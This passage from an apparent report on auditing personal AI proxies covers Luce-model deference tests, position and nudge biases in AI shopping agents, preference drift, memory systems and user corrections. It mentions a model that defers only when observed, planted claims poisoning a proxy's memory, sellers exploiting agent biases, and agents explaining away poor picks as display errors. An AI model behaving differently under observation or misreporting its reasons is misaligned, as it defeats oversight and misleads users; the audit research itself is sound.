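When the model chooses between a steel and a plastic kettle, 30% of its picks follow its own rule and the rest follow Ana's. When a glass kettle is added, the model picks it in two thirds of the cases where it follows its own rule, but in only a quarter of those where it follows Ana's. Just 16% of the remaining steel or plastic picks then follow the model's rule, so the odds between steel and plastic move towards Ana's 2 to 1.

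Suleymanov proves that adding some option must change the odds between at least one pair of the others, unless α is 0 or 1 or the two sets of utilities are proportional. The auditor may have to try several combinations to find such a change. In one of the paper's examples, the person and the model rank three options in opposite orders, yet the odds between the top and bottom options are even whether or not the middle one is offered.

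If the odds never change, the proxy might defer completely, ignore Ana completely, or share her tastes.

### How many queries the test takes

A change from 1.61 to 1.78 is easy to miss by chance. The usual formula for comparing two sets of odds, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, is:

n = 7.85 × (1/0.617 + 1/0.383 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.225) / (ln 1.78 − ln 1.61)²

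This comes to roughly 8,800 queries on each menu. A well-chosen combination requires fewer. Adding steel to the menu changes the odds of plastic over glass more, from 0.69 to 0.60, and about 4,100 queries per menu would be enough to detect that. But the auditor doesn't know in advance which combination is best.

A small model that takes one second per query would answer 17,600 queries in about five hours. At one a minute, Ana would need nearly 300 hours, and she would soon start repeating answers from memory.

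Testing the property on every possible menu is impractical, even when the chooser is a model. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus in the test. If the test covers every menu that could be drawn from Ana's forty articles, √d is about 4.7 million. An auditor therefore has to pick a few promising combinations, and finding no change in those doesn't rule out a change in the others.

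### Recovering the two sets of preferences

If the auditor also has Ana's choice probabilities, the size of the change reveals α. Let x be the steel kettle, y the plastic one, S the menu of three and T the menu of two. Write p for the proxy's probabilities and h for Ana's:

D = p(x,S) · p(y,T) − p(y,S) · p(x,T)

C = p(x,S) · h(y,T) − p(y,S) · h(x,T) + h(x,S) · p(y,T) − h(y,S) · p(x,T)

α = D / C

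D is zero when the proxy's odds are the same on both menus. C compares the proxy's odds on each menu with Ana's on the other. In the kettle example, D is 0.0146 and C is 0.0208, which give the correct α of 0.7. The auditor can then subtract 0.7 times Ana's probabilities from the proxy's and divide by 0.3 to get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. These are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, as are the model's own utilities.

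The formula is very sensitive to errors in Ana's data. If the auditor estimates her utility for steel at 1.8 instead of 2, the formula gives an α of 0.83, and at 2.2 it gives 0.60. Estimating her odds to within 10% would take about 1,900 choices between the same two kettles, which is far more than Ana can make.

Suleymanov suggests that the human choices could be synthetic. An auditor could invent a user with known utilities, give the proxy that user's record, and measure how far it defers. This is practical, but the result for an invented user may not hold for Ana.

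If the proxy's choice probabilities match Ana's on every menu, the method also cannot distinguish full compliance from full alignment, so it cannot show whether she would be safe if the proxy deferred to her less. Running the proxy without her data, as in the earlier baseline test, would give only a rough estimate of v.

Without Ana's choices, the auditor can still recover both sets of utilities if there are at least four options, but cannot tell which set is Ana's. The procedure sets the first option's utility to 1 in both sets. For each other option, it uses the proxy's probabilities on four menus to form a cubic equation. The solutions include that option's utility in each set and usually a false value. Each pair of solutions to an option's equation gives a value of α, and the auditor keeps the pairs that give the same α for every option.

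In Suleymanov's example, the person's utilities for the four options are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the model's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and α is 0.75. The equation for the second option has three solutions: 2, 0.8 and 1.34. If the two utilities are 2 and 0.8, α is 0.75 or 0.25. If they are 2 and 1.34, α is 0.41 or 0.59. They can't be 0.8 and 1.34, because that would require a negative probability. For the third option, α could be 0.75, 0.25, 0.06 or 0.94. Only 0.75 and 0.25 are possible for both options.

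No amount of data from the proxy can show which set of preferences is the user's and which is the model's own. Suppose a proxy follows one set three times in four and the other set the rest of the time. It would make the same choices whether the first set belonged to the user or to the model. The auditor can still learn how far apart the two sets are, which is useful, but needs other evidence to tell whose is whose.

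An auditor may need very little data to tell which utilities are the user's and which are the proxy's own. Suppose the auditor has recovered both sets of kettle utilities from a menu with a fourth kettle. Ana would pick steel over glass 67% of the time if one set is hers and 20% if the other is. Ten independent choices from her would be enough to identify her set correctly more than nine times in ten. Replacing her profile with another person's could also help, since the user's utilities should change while the proxy's own stay the same.

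Suleymanov also proposes comparing α in a monitored laboratory with α in ordinary use, to catch a model that defers only when it is observed. The labelling problem affects this comparison too, because a value of 0.7 in ordinary use could equally be 0.3.

### Where the assumptions fail

People break Luce's rule as well. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), which tests whether the options on a menu affect the choices of a decision model called Jev, cites work on human exceptions going back to 1960, when the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out the problem with near-duplicates. Suppose Ana likes a film-star profile and a report on the water budget equally. If the platform adds a second, nearly identical report, she will probably still read the profile half the time and split the rest between the two reports. Her odds of picking the profile over the first report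 have doubled, a much bigger change than from 1.61 to 1.78, and no second set of preferences is involved. Later experiments found that adding a clearly inferior version of a product makes people more likely to buy the better version, and that people favour compromise options.

A proxy that copied these habits perfectly would fail the added-option test. Suleymanov's model rules this out by assuming that the person's choices obey IIA. When the auditor has only the proxy's picks, the assumption is that the proxy treats its user as obeying IIA. An auditor can reduce the problem by leaving out near-duplicates and inferior versions, and by calculating α from several combinations of options. Under the model, every combination should give the same α, between 0 and 1.

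Both sets of preferences can also come from Ana herself. In the previous section, she preferred city politics at breakfast and film stars late at night. If her proxy has learned both habits and the auditor pools queries from both times of day, the odds will shift just as they do when a proxy has preferences of its own. The auditor should therefore keep the time of day fixed and should not assume that a second set of preferences came from the model.

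The added-option test can also miss preferences that the proxy does have. The Luce Alignment Model assumes that the proxy alternates between two rules, but a reward model usually adds scores together, and the test is unsuitable for proxies that do this. Suppose a proxy gives each kettle a score of 0.7 · ln u + 0.3 · ln v. This is equivalent to a single set of utilities, 1.62 for steel, 1 for plastic and 1.52 for glass. On the full menu it picks them 39%, 24% and 37% of the time, almost exactly like the proxy in the first table. But its odds of picking steel over plastic are 1.62 on every menu, so the test detects nothing. If the auditor then sees that its picks differ from Ana's, Suleymanov's method gives α = 0, meaning that the proxy ignores her, when in fact her tastes have more than twice the weight of the model's.

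The method also requires every option to have some chance of being picked, because a model that always gives the same answer has no odds to compare. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and at zero the model gives its most probable answer every time. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) used a temperature of zero in its main experiments, with each question put to each of its 12 models once. This is common practice, but odds can't be estimated by repeating questions at that setting.

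Raising the temperature produces variation, but the amount depends on the temperature chosen. If a proxy answers with a single word, a temperature of 0.5 squares its odds. The odds of choosing steel over plastic would then rise from 2.59 to 3.16 when glass joins the menu. That change is easier to detect, but the formula would give an α of 1.56. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the auditor would know, at least in this case, that something was wrong. Where the maker allows it, the auditor can avoid both the temperature setting and the thousands of queries by reading the model's answer probabilities directly.

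Finally, a proxy can make a bad pick because of a false belief rather than a bad preference. It might choose the glass kettle because it wrongly predicts that glass will last longer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates false beliefs from bad preferences by asking a model for its beliefs, estimating its utilities from its choices, and working out how much of the loss comes from each. Like the added-option test, this method describes behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. But the distinction matters for the repair, because a proxy with false beliefs about glass needs better information about kettles rather than more data on Ana.

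### Randomized shopping experiments

Auditors can also look for a model's own preferences without assuming a formula for how it combines them with Ana's. They change something on the menu that shouldn't matter to her, such as the order of the listings, and see whether the model's picks change. This works even on a model that always makes the same pick from the same menu.

The two main experiments of this kind tested mostly large, general-purpose shopping agents, usually without information about a particular user. They therefore show what the models choose by default, but are weaker evidence of how far a small personal proxy would defer to its user's preferences.

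Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products from Amazon in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one for a "typical person". For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages with random positions and badges and random changes to price, rating and number of reviews. They then fitted a standard choice model, which is Luce's rule with a utility built from these features. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, their estimates imply:

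| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Add "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Cut price by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

A preference for certain positions is the clearest evidence of a leaning, because position carries no information about a product when the order is random. All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns: GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product up a row raised its chance of being picked as much as cutting its price by more than half. At that rate, the model would be equally likely to pick a $40 kettle in the top row and an identical $19 one in the bottom row.

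A badge or a rating is harder to interpret, since it may carry real information. Some of the researchers' simpler tests avoid this difficulty, because no ordinary taste explains choosing the worse of two otherwise identical products. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better one 28.7% of the time. In similar tests, models sometimes explained a poor pick by dismissing the difference as a display error or a temporary discount.

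The models also differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some staplers never sold. If Ana's profile has no information about watches, the watch she gets may depend on which company's model her proxy uses.

Instructions did not eliminate the position effects. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row. Telling them to prioritize price made all three much more sensitive to price, but some effect of position remained. The effects also persisted when the agents received a plain text list, which is closer than a web page to what Ana's proxy would get.

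In the December 2025 revision of their study, Allouah and colleagues report that agents have improved on simple tasks with one clearly best choice, but that strong position effects remain and vary between providers and versions. In a poster for the revised study, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues again describe a penalty for sponsored products and a large gain from the platform's endorsement.

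A model's preferences can change abruptly when a new version is released. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row, and one Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points.

Sellers can exploit these leanings. The researchers gave a second model the sales figures and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. About three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

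### Comparing agents with people

ACES has no human comparison group. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, provide one. Their system, ABxLab, edits web pages before an agent reads them. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, each a choice between two similar products, and had 30 people make 50 choices each on the same pairs. In some trials, one product carried an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!", which the researchers call a nudge. The table gives the change in the chance of picking a product, in percentage points:

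| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Viewed first | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +5 | +9 | +4 | +10 |
| GPT-5 | +62 | +25 | +17 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +47 | +33 | −9 | +37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +49 | +34 | −2 | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +8 | +9 | −35 | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +3 | −1 | +89 | +1 |

Only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on people. Averaged over the four features, the effect was about 7 points for people and 13 to 31 for the models. The strongest nudge was the claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. When the two products had equal ratings and prices, nudges shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62 points on average, though some nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", offered the buyer a real benefit.

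This comparison probably exaggerates how extreme the models are. The human figures are averages across 30 people with different tastes. If half of them always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though everyone cared a great deal about it. A single model has no such differences to average out. For Ana, the relevant comparison is between her proxy's sensitivity to price and her own, which may differ greatly from the average shopper's. The argument about averaging is weaker for position, since few people consistently prefer whichever product they saw first.

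*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, cites evidence that changing a price in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about unstated details, such as what competing products cost. A proxy's apparent preference for cheap goods could therefore come partly from these assumptions.

Agents and people may weigh features differently even when they make similar choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* presented purchases as either pleasurable or practical. Like people, the models chose premium products more often in the pleasurable version, but the wording changed their sensitivity to price and quality differently than it changed people's. Some of the models had only four billion parameters, so this result at least covers systems closer in size to a personal proxy.

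Cherep and colleagues also gave the agents profiles of the user. The nudge effect nearly vanished when the profile said the user distrusts expert recommendations, but when it said the user highly values them, the agents almost always followed the nudge and largely ignored price and ratings. The agents treated a stated preference as nearly all-or-nothing. If Ana writes that she prefers a durable kettle, her proxy might buy the most durable one at any price, which isn't what she meant.

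A single compliance parameter fits the results from ABxLab and ACES poorly. The agents in ABxLab followed a stated preference too strictly, while those in ACES kept favouring the top row after being told to ignore position. A proxy could have an α near 1 for durability and a much lower one for listing order, and a single overall figure would hide the difference.

### Checking a small proxy for leanings

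The largest order effect in ABxLab came from GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, which nearly always bought the product it viewed first. GPT-5 Nano had almost no order effect on the original pairs but favoured the second product by 44 points when ratings and prices were equal. Small models may be more prone to order effects, but their behaviour varies too much to predict from size. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models, in which position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. A proxy that has to answer quickly on a phone would probably run at low reasoning effort.

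An auditor can check whether menu order affects the choices of Ana's proxy by shuffling each menu several times and counting how often the pick changes. The test needs no answers from Ana, and a few dozen menus are enough to detect an effect as large as GPT-4.1 Nano's. A reward model that scores each listing separately will pass because order can't affect its scores, but those scores can still favor certain brands.

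To check whether the proxy has a brand preference of its own, the auditor can swap the brand names on two kettle listings and leave everything else unchanged. If the proxy's choice follows the brand, and nothing in Ana's data concerns brands, the preference probably came from the model or from other users' choices. Ana may share that preference, so the auditor still has to ask her.

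## Changes over time and response to correction

*Drift* is a change over time in how well a proxy's choices fit its user. For example, Ana's proxy kept choosing tyre reviews all summer, although a bad knee had ended her cycling in the spring. An audit in March, before she stopped, would have passed the proxy. Auditors therefore need at least two measurements to detect drift.

Suppose the proxy matched Ana's choices on 80% of menus in March and 70% in September. The drop could have several causes. Ana's preferences may have changed without the proxy receiving any evidence of it. The proxy may have received evidence, but its profile or adapter for her may not have been updated to reflect it. The maker may have updated the underlying model. The proxy's own selections may also have changed what Ana wants, though that can instead raise the match rate. Or the September menus may just have been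 harder, in which case neither Ana nor the proxy has changed.

### Replaying the same menus

To tell these apart, an auditor needs to keep the March menus, both sets of picks and a copy of the March proxy. In September, Ana and the proxy choose from the March menus again, so the menus are equally difficult both times.

| Cause | Proxy on the March menus | Ana on the March menus | Test that settles it |
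|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changed and the proxy has no sign of it | Same picks | New answers on some subjects | Search her record since March for any trace of the change |
| The stored picture is stale | Same picks | New answers on some subjects | Build a new profile from her whole record and see whether the match rate recovers |
| The maker updated the model | New picks from one date on | Same answers | Run the March model with today's profile |
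| The proxy's selections changed Ana | Same or new picks | Answers closer to what the proxy has been passing on | Compare with subjects or periods in which the proxy did not choose |

Ana's answers would vary a little even if nothing had changed, so the auditor should compare the variation with her retest agreement over two weeks in March. Old news also loses its appeal, so the menus should pair articles that won't go out of date, such as a guide to the city budget and an actor's life story.

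A stored profile can also lose information that is still true. The proxy's picks on the March menus then change even though Ana's own answers don't. A model update can produce the same pattern, so an auditor can find the cause by restoring the March profile and the March model one at a time and checking which one corrects the picks.

When a proxy's choices change, a model update is the easiest cause to detect. The auditor can run a few hundred menus through the old and new versions on the same day, without asking the user anything. The effect can be large. For example, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed which row of a shop page it favoured. An update also reaches every user at once, unlike a change in one user's circumstances.

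People's preferences shift within months. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants named something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again two weeks later. Participants went ahead with 470 of these plans, and after 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. At face value, that is about one such shift per person every six months. However, some of the movement must be ordinary inconsistency, and participants had chosen preferences they thought the event might change.

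### When the proxy changes its user

A proxy can agree with Ana more and more because she has come to want what it gives her. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model this with a number x between −1 and 1 for a person's opinion or taste. For Ana, let −1 mean that she wants no celebrity news and 1 that she wants nothing else. A recommendation u lies on the same scale. Each time she reads what the system recommends, her taste moves:

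new x = α · x₀ + β · x + (1 − α − β) · u

Here x₀ is the taste she started with, which her taste always tends back towards, and α and β are fixed weights. If she ignores the recommendation, u drops out and her taste moves back towards x₀. She and the platform both gain more when u is close to x.

If the system makes the same recommendation every time and she always reads it, her taste settles where the new x equals the old one:

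long-run x = η · x₀ + (1 − η) · u, where η = α / (1 − β)

Suppose Ana starts at −0.6, the proxy keeps passing on a mix at 0.4, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. Then η is 0.5, and she ends up halfway between her starting point and the mix, at −0.1. The table uses a simple measure of agreement, which is 1 minus half the distance between x and u.

| Rounds of reading | Ana's taste | Distance from the recommendation | Agreement |
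|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.52 | 74% |
| Long run | −0.10 | 0.50 | 75% |

The proxy in this example has learned nothing about Ana. It made the same recommendation throughout, and her choices shifted toward it. Spot checks in which she chose without seeing the recommendation would find the same improvement, because the choices she makes on her own have changed too.

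Ana's answers to the March menus would show that her taste has changed but not why. Switching the proxy off for a while could reveal the reason. In the model, her taste goes from −0.10 back to −0.43 after one round without the proxy, and to −0.54 after two. An interest she lost because of her knee would not come back during the pause.

This works in the model because Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that x₀ never changes. They tested their results only in simulations, and a real person's taste may stay where the recommendations left it. A randomized comparison does not need that assumption. The proxy would send Ana random articles on a randomly chosen half of her topics, and the auditor would compare how far her taste moved in each half. One person has too few topics for a clear answer, so the test needs many users.

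Mollabagher and Naghizadeh mainly study how people can protect themselves. In their model, someone who reads a little less whenever her opinion has moved too far from x₀ can keep the shift within a limit she sets. Real people rarely have a record of their original opinions, but Ana's March answers would give her one. If the proxy has taught her to enjoy reports on the water budget, an audit can measure that influence, but she has to decide whether it was welcome.

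### Changes that the user never announces

Ana may never tell her proxy that she has stopped cycling, and may only mention a knee operation. Li and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether models can infer such changes. Its conversation histories are synthetic, because real conversations don't record when a preference changed or why. Each of the 360 simulated users has six months of conversation, about 4,300 turns on average. Life events change some of their preferences, and the users mention these events without stating the new preference. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct answers. The model has to choose among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the replies fits the old preference.

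The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects appear across all the models but are small. The models did almost as badly when preferences had not changed, so most of the failures have some other cause.

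In a smaller experiment that isolates the problem better, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% on 200 questions about changed preferences. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, so the history's length was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. People find it easier to infer the new preference, and when three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions, a majority picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time.

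Searching the history for passages that resemble the question made all five models in that test less accurate. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event on 18.5% of questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it on 22.1%. A message about a knee operation shares few words with a menu of tyre reviews, so Ana would do better to tell her proxy directly that she has stopped cycling.

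### Keeping old facts and accepting new ones

A proxy that updates quickly also forgets quickly. The simplest way to keep an estimate of someone's taste current is to move it a fraction λ of the way towards each new choice:

new estimate = (1 − λ) · old estimate + λ · latest choice

A higher λ makes the estimate adapt faster to a new taste but also makes it less steady. If λ is 0.02, the estimate takes about 34 choices to get halfway to the new taste. If λ is 0.2, it takes about three, but a single stray click moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward the clicked item.

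Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMem*, found a similar conflict in systems that store information as text. They generated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for ten synthetic users. At five quarterly checkpoints, five memory systems each filled in a form about the user's current circumstances, habits and preferences. Every system scored lower at the last checkpoint than at the first, by 4.4 to 16.7 points, and preferences accounted for most of the decline.

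One system, A-Mem, adds a linked note each time a habit recurs. By the last checkpoint it had the best score on habits that had stayed the same. But its score on preferences that had just changed fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the fifth, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the way it merges new statements into old notes. HippoRAG2 stores each new statement beside the old one and averaged 68% on changed preferences, compared with 56% to 59% for the other systems. SimpleMem, which repeatedly condenses its records, correctly reported one user's preference for technical white papers at three checkpoints, then lost it as entries about workshops and cooking accumulated. Ana's proxy could lose her preference for durable kettles the same way, because she buys a kettle every few years but reads the news every day.

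Having the right record is not enough either. The systems scored between 52 and 57 out of 100 when asked about a habit by name, but only between 5 and 10 when a situation called for the same habit without naming it. Xie and colleagues trace more than 93% of the failures they sampled to the evidence the memory returned, rather than to the model that wrote the answer. This includes cases where the record existed but the search did not find it. An auditor who finds Ana's profile correct still has to test the picks.

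*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work closer to a proxy's, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. Its 56 users are also invented, with more than 2,000 preferences that appear, lapse and change between tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 50.3% of attempts, and on all four attempts for 33.7% of tasks. Average scores generally fell as each user's sequence of tasks went on, but the histories also grew longer, so the fall can't be attributed to changed preferences alone.

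Giving the agents each user's true preferences for the task raised the Claude models' average only from 46.0 to 51.2, so out-of-date memory explains a small part of their failures. Chen and colleagues found that agents often picked popular or highly rated items instead of items that fit the user's record. Proxies with too little data show the same bias towards majority taste.

### Real changes and planted ones

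A proxy that accepts every update will accept some that did not come from Ana. If it reads documents or web pages, another party can place a claim about her tastes where the proxy may mistake it for her own. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built 2,400 synthetic episodes to test whether systems can tell the difference. Some contain a real change of mind and some a planted claim, while others contain sarcasm or a remark that applies to only one project. On the 480 episodes they held back for testing:

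| System | Followed real changes | Followed planted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the newest statement | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Trusts only what arrives directly from the user | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE's memory component uses a model of three billion parameters, a realistic size for a proxy. The component checks each claim against the whole history and separates lasting preferences from passing ones. It sets doubtful claims aside and drops them after about two weeks unless something confirms them. When attackers tailored their claims to the system, it followed 24.7% of them. The filter that trusts only the user followed about as many (22.1%) but still rejected more real changes.

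Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on simple rules. Suppose a rule looks only at where a claim came from and how long ago something last confirmed the old belief. Against the most capable attacker their assumptions allow:

share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far planted claims still differ from real changes on those two features. If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts 20% of planted claims must reject at least half of real changes. The proxy can do better than this limit by asking Ana, because her answer is new information. CAPTURE asks when it is very unsure which action to take, which happened on 7.8% of interactions in the tests. Removing the questions lowered its score on real changes by 3.6 points.

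The system kept most of its advantage when the researchers replayed histories collected from 40 real people over two to three weeks. However, the researchers planted the claims themselves, so this part of the study shows little about real attacks.

### Monitoring one user

An auditor who looks for drift after every spot check can't use the margin of error meant for a single audit, because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test solves this problem with a running score that starts at 1. To detect a drop in the match rate from 80% to 70%, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 after each match and by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 after each mismatch, and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If the true rate is still 80%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

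If the true rate is 70%, the logarithm of the score rises on average by 0.7 · ln 0.875 + 0.3 · ln 1.5, or 0.0282, with each check. The alarm therefore takes about

ln 20 / 0.0282 ≈ 106 spot checks

At five checks a week, that takes 21 weeks. The wait varies a lot, and more than one audit in ten would need over 200 checks.

These figures assume that the proxy already matched 70% of the time when monitoring began. If it matches 80% of the time at first, the score will typically fall to about 0.08 after 100 checks. If the proxy then gets worse, the alarm takes about 200 more checks. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This shortens the delay to about 80 checks, but a healthy proxy will eventually set off a false alarm, on average after about 1,100 checks, or four years at five checks a week.

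Ana can shorten the wait by doing more checks. With one a week, detection takes two years, and with twenty a week, about five weeks. How many are worth doing depends on what drift costs her. If she does k checks a week, each costing c, and drift costs her L a week and begins once every T weeks, then

cost per week = c · k + L · 106 / (k · T)

which is lowest when k = √(106 · L / (c · T)). Suppose a check takes her one minute, a drifted proxy wastes 20 minutes of her week, and drift begins about once a year. She should then do about six checks a week and expect to wait 17 weeks for the alarm. If drift cost her four times as much, she should check twice as often.

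Scoring each subject separately can reveal drift much sooner, but only if the drift is concentrated in one subject. A fall in the overall match rate from 80% to 70% may mean slightly worse picks everywhere, or it may mean that the proxy is now always wrong on one menu in eight, such as those about cycling. A score for cycling alone, designed to detect a match rate of 5%, rises by a factor of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 with each mismatch. An auditor who tracks eight subjects has to raise the threshold from 20 to 160 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and four mismatches in a row are enough to pass it. At five random checks a week, four cycling menus come up in about six weeks, compared with the 21 weeks that the overall score needs.

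### Telling the proxy to stop

Without waiting for an alarm, Ana can tell the proxy to stop choosing cycling articles. The auditor can then test whether it stops and whether it later starts again.

Platforms have begun to offer such controls. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the one that their employer, Meta, runs on Instagram and Facebook. Users see a list of interests that a model has inferred from their activity, and can add or remove entries. What they enter takes priority over later inferences. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested, and 29% were passing interests.

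Guo and colleagues found that when Instagram users added interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them later the same day. In a randomized experiment, switching off everything that acts on a new interest lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so many of the matching videos would have arrived anyway. Removing an interest looks harder than adding one. Extending the filter to content that resembles a removed interest cut same-day reappearances by 11.8% compared with the older filter. People liked the videos matching their added interests more often than other recommendations, but skipped them slightly more and watched them for 10% less time, so a system that judged the edits by viewing time would treat the added interests as mistakes.

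*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of an editable profile for political news, run in late 2021 with 102 Americans. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half also had sliders to set how much they wanted to read about each of 11 topics and from which political side.

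People whose feeds started out fairly or very extreme used the sliders to make them more moderate, by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, while similar people without sliders changed theirs little. Those who started with moderate feeds moved slightly towards the extremes. Political variety fell by about the same amount in both groups, and people with sliders reported enjoying the system less. None of the differences between the groups remains significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. The slider settings made up 60% of each article's score, so they were bound to move the feed, whereas editing a profile that a language model reads has no guaranteed effect. An hour is also too short to show whether a correction lasts.

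Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that directly on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones, with five runs for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting). In the first phase, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on the topic. The researchers then replayed its viewing record to TikTok from new accounts, which gave them several accounts with the same history.

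For the next 200 videos, two clones skipped everything, and two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed. In a preliminary test with cooking as the topic, the share was 30.5% for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The button did significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 main runs.

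In the last phase, also 200 videos long, one clone in each pair resumed watching the topic while the other continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the clone that resumed received significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Share of feed after the first phase | Share for an account with no interests | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
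| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An explicit correction seems to last longer than a habit of skipping, though five runs per topic is not many. The account had started watching the topic again before a relapse, and a recommender could reasonably treat that as renewed interest, so a relapse here is not simply a failure to follow the user's earlier signals. The experiment doesn't show whether a topic returns when the user merely stops objecting to it, but it does resemble Ana's situation if she bans film stars one morning and clicks on one that night.

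Written instructions are harder to audit because someone has to decide what counts as breaking them. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) collected 65 custom instructions that people had shared on Reddit and had one language model question another that was supposed to follow them. The questioner reported at least one violation for 84.6% of the instructions. Two human annotators then reviewed the flagged conversations. Both found a violation in only 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%.

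Some of the false alarms came from contrived tests. In one, the instruction was to use Australian spelling, and the questioner got a "violation" by asking for American spellings word for word. The confirmed failures often involved instructions that called for different responses in different cases, such as short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to the rest. Clark and colleagues also found that the model consistently put the latest message ahead of the standing instruction. An auditor should therefore test Ana's proxy with both simple and conditional bans, and let Ana judge the doubtful cases.

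An auditor may be able to clone a proxy just by copying a file, whereas cloning a TikTok account took a good deal of reverse engineering. After Ana bans cycling articles, the auditor can make several copies of her proxy and give each one menus in which a cycling article would previously have won. If a copy picks no cycling articles in 300 menus, its true rate of picking them is probably below 1%. One copy should receive no further signals about cycling, a case the TikTok audit left out. Another should receive an occasional late-night click on a bicycle, to see how many clicks it takes to undo the ban. A third should receive a plain statement that Ana's knee has healed, because a proxy that still never picks cycling articles after that is also failing to respond to her.

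## Manipulation by the generator the proxy screens

Suppose sixteen sellers offer Ana a kettle, and all of them describe their goods honestly. Her proxy scores some kettles too high and others too low, but its scores are right on average. The kettle with the highest score will still tend to be worse than its score suggests, because picking the highest score favors both good kettles and kettles that were scored too high.

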